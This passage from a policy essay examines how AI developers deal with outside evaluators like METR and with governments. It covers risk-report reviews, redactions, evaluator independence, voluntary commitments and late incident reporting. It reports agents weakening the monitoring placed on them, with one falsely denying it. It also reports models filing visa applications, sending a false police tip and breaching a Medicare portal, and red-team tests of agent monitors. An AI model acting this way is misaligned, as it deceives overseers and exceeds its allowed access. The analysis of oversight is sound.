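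A single case can still disprove a general claim. Davis-Besse shows that INPO membership and a good record do not guarantee honest reporting. The cases also show kinds of failure that a model may leave out, such as a regulator giving a company the name of its informant. An overseer can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen.

### How AI differs

INPO compared dozens of utilities, most of which sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by helping one another. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. One company might welcome a rival's embarrassment, or use an inspection to learn the rival's methods. Competition law also limits how closely they can cooperate. But with five companies instead of 50, each bears a larger share of any damage to the industry, so each has more reason to pay for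 inspections.

Anonymity is harder to provide with so few developers. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a misread instruction, but a detailed report about how a frontier model behaved in training might fit only one company and perhaps ten employees. NASA's method would work better for problems that many companies share, or for the much larger number of businesses that use AI models. For other problems, an intermediary might have to leave out so much detail that the report would be of little use.

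Engineers and insurers also know far more about reactors and aircraft than anyone knows about frontier AI. A hundred reactors running for 40 years without a meltdown provide 4,000 reactor-years of evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a meltdown rate above about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Five AI developers that avoided a catastrophe for three years would provide only 15 developer-years, which would rule out only rates above about 18% a year. That is too little evidence for an insurer to set a sensible premium or for an overseer to tell whether a developer was safe or just lucky.

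Both calculations assume that the danger stays the same, which is much less realistic for AI. A reactor that INPO inspected two years ago is still largely the same machine. A developer that releases four models a year would release eight between such visits, and the last might be able to do things the inspectors never thought to test. Pilots' reports from the 1970s can still help prevent accidents, but a report about one AI model may be of little use for overseeing its successor. An AI overseer would need to inspect more often than INPO does and look closely at how a company makes decisions, which may change more slowly than its models.

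## How have AI developers dealt with outside evaluators?

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. INPO takes about ten years to visit a reactor five times. In a risk report, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR examines the argument along with evidence that the public doesn't see. METR has no power to punish Anthropic, and Anthropic decides how much METR may look at, so the arrangement depends almost entirely on the prospect of further dealings.

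### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In a pilot report from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, in which an AI model acts on misaligned aims in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report's full text, a draft critique by its own staff and samples of test data. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

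METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", which Anthropic's tests might not make obvious. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then revised its report and supplied more information, and the published review lists 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Private criticism improved the report, but it also meant that the public read a milder review than Anthropic had. METR published both counts, so readers can at least see that the review changed.

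Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what the company had cut from the public version. METR judged how much had been cut, whether the reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each of them. This kind of review is useful even when the evaluator can't reveal what was cut, because readers learn that there are no unmarked cuts.

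METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review. It could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from Anthropic's evidence, but it mostly had to trust the evidence itself.

The next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again received the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the evidence generally clear and published separate reviews of the original report and a revised one. Two weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses.

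METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 1% or 49%. In the survey, Anthropic also described it as a way of ruling out the danger and referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

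Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report. METR raised the point with Anthropic and expected it to correct the wording, so it dropped the complaint from an updated version of its review.

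METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months in public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report. The outside evidence took time to accumulate, and the review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

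### A veto that Anthropic didn't use

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the May review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. The company also had a general right to veto publication because the two were still testing the process, but METR said it wanted to eliminate that right in future.

A veto does less damage if the public knows that a review is under way. Suppose that half of all risk reports are sound, that METR would criticise 80% of unsound reports and 10% of sound ones, and that the developer vetoes every critical review. If the public knows that METR is reviewing a particular report and no review appears, it can infer that METR was critical, and its confidence that the report is sound should fall from 50% to 11%. If METR reviews only one report in ten and nobody knows which, silence could mean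 that there was no review, and confidence should fall only to 48%.

Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report throughout the process. That permission gave Anthropic a strong reason not to use its veto, which may matter as much as the fact that Anthropic didn't use it.

### From reviewer to guest

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The following month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive such access. The company had also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the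 team's six members received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions.

Anthropic expanded access after METR's criticism in May. This is weak evidence that Anthropic rewards criticism, because other things also changed over the summer. A series of incidents involving misaligned AI agents had led researchers and executives to call for slower development, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Those circumstances might have led Anthropic to invite evaluators in regardless of what they had written about it.

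METR's criticism became sharper as its access grew. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

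### Eleven weeks of research at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious project was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose AI improves the next AI could progress very fast, leaving little time to find and fix dangerous flaws.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work on the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), most of which METR used to analyse data.

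METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it described the uncertainty as high. The main public evidence came from Anthropic's own version of an index, published by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores on many benchmarks. The next table compares the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
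|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

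Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) without the evaluator's consent. METR reported that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

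Outsiders can still criticise METR's reasoning, but they can't settle much without the data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments, which is separate from the computing power that trains the final model. He used an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46% and doubling compute alone by 37%. After allowing for the extra compute, he attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic has internal figures that would help to test this, and METR has seen a variety of them, but Tadepalli can only work with assumptions and what the two have published.

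Anthropic also cancelled part of the project midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as lack of time. The share of computing power that a developer devotes to safety is one of the more valuable things for an evaluator to check, because it is easy to describe generously and hard to observe from outside. METR disclosed the cancellation, so readers know that a result is missing.

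### Two versions of the same report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

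The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below this threshold, but the private report would have made them much less sure.

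METR found no lie in this case, and a system that punishes only false statements would have missed the problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

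Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have affected the timing, but nobody outside the company can tell.

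Critical findings can be evidence of an evaluator's independence because they usually hurt the company. This finding is less convincing evidence of METR's independence because faster progress may attract investors, even though it alarms some legislators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest share offering ever that same month. The finding also suited Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. METR's comments on the wording of the August report are better evidence, because the company gained nothing obvious from them.

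### The letter to Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White said the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing evidence, because the removed information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers.

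White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. This left the committee relying on the good faith of Anthropic and METR. Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions offers little reassurance, because the company supplied most of the evidence for them.

The company's reason for secrecy is a good argument against publishing everything, since the public includes its competitors, but a weaker one against showing the evidence to a few people bound to keep it secret. White did not address that possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but supported another writer's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. A legislature that can compel disclosure doesn't need a good relationship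 with a developer, but if it used that power every time a developer let an evaluator in, developers would have a reason to keep evaluators out.

### Four companies at once

METR has also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents used inside a company operate outside the company's control. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

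Differences in companies' openness can't fully explain the contrast with November, because Anthropic took part in both projects. What each project studied probably matters more. A rival gains little from learning how a company monitors its agents, but could gain a good deal from learning which research methods are working. If so, evaluators will find it hardest to publish evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is one of the things governments most need to know.

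Working with several companies protects an evaluator too. If one of four developers excludes METR after a critical report, METR can continue with the other three, and people will ask why the fourth dropped out. When only one developer takes part, a quarrel can end the project, and outsiders may blame a clash of personalities. But with only four developers, all of them could resent the same criticism, which would leave METR with no developer to work with.

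OpenAI has allowed evaluators in for shorter periods. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved only six days at OpenAI's offices. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described a three-week exercise in which one employee of each tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. Evaluators who have to leave before a company fixes the problems they report can't confirm the fixes.

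In November 2026 OpenAI made agreements for embedded assessments with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics see a gap between the terms and a pledge the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Using four evaluators makes it harder for one friendly organisation to clear the company, but this safeguard is weaker if each studies a separate subject, because none then repeats another's work. The length of the agreements also matters, because an evaluator whose access expires in a few months has to think about renewal while writing its report.

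### Is METR independent?

Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered with an unqualified no.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, even if the ties were only between the managers who control the accountant's career and the client's managers.

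The financial objections are less direct. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR grew out of a research centre funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

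METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges thinks few of METR's staff evaluate models. Unlike a bank, which can't opt out of supervision, Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges therefore considers Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors badly misleading.

METR's own statements address some of these points. METR acknowledges that companies give it access and tokens, and says it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from elsewhere, METR finds free tokens convenient but doesn't need them to survive, although the figure doesn't show where the donors' wealth comes from. METR has also written that it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It agrees with Gyges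 on that point, and it was other people who exaggerated its role.

In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges describes the same danger. Disclosing it doesn't remove it, but readers can allow for a bias they know about.

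The argument about social ties is harder to answer, because disclosing those ties doesn't weaken them. The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and they still deferred to the banks they worked in. METR's staff are working in a developer's offices, among people who share their interests and many of their fears about AI. Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that uses the company's computers, desks and data depends on it operationally, at least in the everyday sense.

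Gyges's argument is mostly about what METR's ties might lead it to do, and what METR has published fits the charge only in part. METR has called a client's evidence inadequate, exposed a miscounted survey answer and pointed out that a public report was less candid than the private one, which a timid evaluator would probably not have done. But in every review for which it published an overall judgement, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low at the time. This agreement doesn't show whether METR was lenient, because an honest evaluator would also have agreed if the risk was low. Criticising the evidence while accepting the conclusion would also suit an evaluator that wanted to be both respected and invited back.

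### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, proposed a way to make such suspicions easier to test. She argued in September 2026 that companies' safety claims are so vague that talk of "verifying" them is premature. Outside investigators should instead behave more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about the risk, looking for inventive tests, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

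She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from one another. This is hard now because competitors face legal and social obstacles to exchanging detailed information in private, and what they publish is rarely detailed enough to copy. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have much less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do. Third, people could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to hire an overly friendly one.

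The auditor's honesty condition, L ≤ qR, illustrates the last of these benefits. Suppose continued access to a developer is worth 10 to an evaluator (L). If outsiders can study the evidence and have a 50% chance of noticing a lenient judgement (q), the evaluator has reason to be honest as long as its reputation (R) is worth at least 20. If the developer redacts most of the evidence and the chance falls to 10%, the evaluator's reputation has to be worth at least 100. Redactions therefore weaken the evaluator's incentive to be honest as well as the reader's understanding, even if the developer makes them for honest reasons.

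Cotra accepts that there are limits on what evaluators can publish, because they have little time and companies have secrets to protect. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR explained its methods but didn't include its code or the prompts it had given to AI models. She still thought that a careful reader could interpret that evidence about as well as she could. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came six weeks after her essay, fell well short of this standard. Cotra had not seen the unredacted version, so she relied on the public text when she argued that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

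An evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might have seen much less. Anthropic gave METR data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. It probably would not have shared these if competitors could have read them. With full publication, the difference between the private August report and the public one might have gone unnoticed. A developer's internal data can also help evaluators ask better questions later, even if nobody else sees it.

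A second evaluator could repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings. It would publish only whether it had reached the same conclusions. This wouldn't help outside scientists, but it would raise the chance of catching a lenient judgement without giving secrets to competitors. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

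### Could the relationship enforce itself?

METR and Anthropic clearly expect to deal with each other again, and both benefit. METR gets information that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, and Anthropic gets a credible witness when legislators, customers or investors doubt what it reports about itself. The promises have also become clearer. By November 2026 METR had an explicit right to disclose redactions and say how much they mattered, and it used that right to Anthropic's disadvantage.

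METR can find a weak argument or a misleading summary in what Anthropic gives it, but it is much less likely to find something the company leaves out. Suppose that 5% of the relevant staff know about a hidden problem, and that each of them has a 50% chance of mentioning it in an interview. Interviewing 15 randomly chosen staff would then reveal the problem about 32% of the time, and interviewing 100 would reveal it about 92% of the time. If Anthropic chose the interviewees, the chance could be much lower. Six evaluators who spend months in the building and talk to people over lunch may learn more than they would from formal interviews, which is the best argument for giving evaluators employee-like access.

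If METR found that Anthropic had concealed something, it could stop working with the company. But METR would then lose access and the public would lose information, so Anthropic might reasonably doubt that METR would do it. Publishing a criticism is a more believable threat, because doing so strengthens METR's reputation. How much the criticism affects Anthropic depends on how others react, since METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a model. Anthropic can also remove the supporting evidence from the criticism, but the November terms don't allow it to conceal the removal.

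Anthropic has the stronger threat, since it can end METR's access at any time. So far it has responded to criticism by letting METR see more. But METR has never told the public that one of Anthropic's models was too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how the company would respond if it did. Anthropic's tolerance of smaller criticisms is weak evidence, for the same reason that a developer's honesty about modest problems is weak evidence of how it would handle a serious one.

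The relationship between METR and Anthropic may also have less time to mature than earlier ones did. INPO and the nuclear utilities have had more than 40 years to learn what to expect of each other. METR and Anthropic had been reviewing risk reports together for about a year when METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If that continues, a two-month review will cover about twice as much change in the models as before, and Anthropic may face decisions that seriously test its promises before either side has much experience of keeping them.

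## Have AI developers kept their word to governments?

METR can only ask a developer for information, but a government can require it by law. Governments have often asked for promises instead. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made voluntary commitments in Washington, in Seoul and most recently in Britain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other firms agreed to ten principles in Britain in December 2026, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. As far as outsiders can tell, the companies have kept their older promises unevenly.

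### Scoring the 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect the models' weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

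Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

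The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Suppose half of companies keep a given promise, and those that break it never publish evidence of keeping it. If 90% of the companies that keep it publish such evidence, a company's silence should lower an outsider's confidence that it kept the promise from 50% to 9%. If only 20% publish, confidence should fall only to 44%. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft, so the low scores for protecting weights are weaker evidence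 of broken promises than they seem.

A high score doesn't show that the promises changed anything, since a company may have planned to do the same things anyway. Some promises were too vague to break, such as one to empower "trust and safety teams". The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business, and come with public reports on what the company did to meet them.

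### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so. Four more companies joined later.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document on time. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft by the deadline, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in the twelve policies would have scored 52%, so an impossible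 standard does not fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only the written policies, and a company can write a good policy without following it.

In March 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The missing report was easy to notice because people expected one with each major release. If Google had published a report on time but left out an unwelcome result, the omission would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

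### Policies that companies can rewrite

A company can change the limits it sets for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

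Such a clause could discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, because the rival would gain less of an advantage if others followed. But it also lets one company's lapse spread. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of dropping a safeguard. Without such clauses, each developer has a 90% chance of keeping it that year. If every developer follows the first to drop it, each one's chance of keeping it falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, because all five must hold.

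Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its policy had been to pause development if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. The new version dropped the promise to do this regardless of what rivals did. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version also committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, which METR later reviewed.

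Anthropic announced the change openly, so a government that relied on the old promise could at least learn of it. The revision still seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep within its limits. If a developer can rewrite a promise when it becomes burdensome, the promise gives little assurance in the cases that matter most. An overseer should therefore record what a policy required when the developer began training a model, and ask for an explanation if the requirement has changed by release.

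### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments. For the companies, the signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

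Under the accord, each company will

- adopt internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems
- have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- set up a committee of its board to review the internal and external auditors' reports

The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong, and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

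The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met Trump's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. The deadlines in the next table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column covers what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
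| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
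| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether it met, if the company says so |

The accord is clearer than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, such as the December 31 deadline for each company to hire an auditor. But the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. And according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, each company will only "aim to" have its committee meet by January 31, so a company could miss that date without breaking its word.

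### Who would notice a breach?

The accord is a relational contract, so it can restrain the companies only if someone would notice a breach. A company's staff, the auditor it hires, and its directors are best placed to see one. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, so the government might learn of an unfavorable report only from someone with a reason to keep quiet.

An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat's existing system. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The December schedule requires each company to hire an auditor but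 includes no such conditions.

Trump's hope that the companies would police each other resembles the way nuclear utilities inspect one another's plants. To illustrate how the threat of regulation might deter a breach, suppose that a breach, once public, would raise the chance of a strict new law by 10 percentage points, and that the law would cost each signatory 200. The company that broke its word would then expect to lose 20, and the other five 100 between them. If half of all breaches became public, a company would have reason to keep a promise unless it could gain more than 10 by breaking it. The other companies would have even more reason to prevent a breach.

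Unlike the utilities, AI companies don't inspect one another, so the five might learn of the breach no sooner than the public. The threat of a law is also weak. Duball writes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. If a public breach raised the chance of a law by only 1 percentage point, the expected loss from breaking a promise would fall from 10 to 1.

The companies have other things to lose, such as government contracts, officials' goodwill, and customers who dislike bad publicity. These losses could outweigh the threat of a law, but they depend on how angry officials are at the time, which a developer can't easily predict. Officials might even overlook a breach if the developer has a good relationship with the White House.

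### Incidents reported late

The new arrangement faced its first real test within two weeks. In late September, Anthropic discovered that models it was testing had misused outside systems months earlier. On October 8 it told the State Department that one model had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model had not broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

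Governments depend heavily on developers to detect incidents like these. A false visa application looks like any other, and Anthropic itself needed more than four months to find the one from May. After discovering the incidents, it took at least another week to tell the government. It may have needed that time to work out what had happened and whether it was still going on.

The task force responded the next day that notifying the government of such incidents and repairing the damage were "not optional" for any AI company. It warned that it would not tolerate delays, but named no penalty and cited no law requiring companies to report. Curi and colleagues described the statement as a departure from an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name".

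Publicly rebuking the company that came forward could lead others to disclose less, but a rebuke for reporting late would encourage disclosure if companies that reported promptly could count on gentler treatment. The task force has not explained how it will treat prompt reporting, though it may do so as it develops its plans. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting did not discuss any new rules.

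OpenAI has published far more cases. It released six reports with its voluntary disclosure framework in September, and Fortune counted 19 by October 16 in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, so the public typically learned of them three to five months later. Four days after that count, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

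These disclosures are some evidence of candour, but OpenAI began publishing them only after outsiders had learned of the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki. By then regulators, journalists and customers were already asking what else had happened, so the company had less to lose by answering. Duball also mentions a New York Times report that, months before the break-in, OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models. If so, the company had some warning well before it began disclosing incidents.

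The most serious delay involved the Australian government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

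How to judge OpenAI's delay of two months or more depends on when it found the breach. If staff knew in June, the company withheld news of an intrusion from the government whose system was breached. If they found it in September while searching old records, the company reported it fairly promptly but had monitored its agents badly. A penalty for late reporting would help in the first case but could make the second worse by discouraging companies from looking for old incidents. An overseer can distinguish the two only if it can see when staff first noticed something, so any reporting system should require that date as well as the date of the incident.

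### The government's secret framework

Developers have also had reason to wonder what to expect from the US government. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary and gives officials no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

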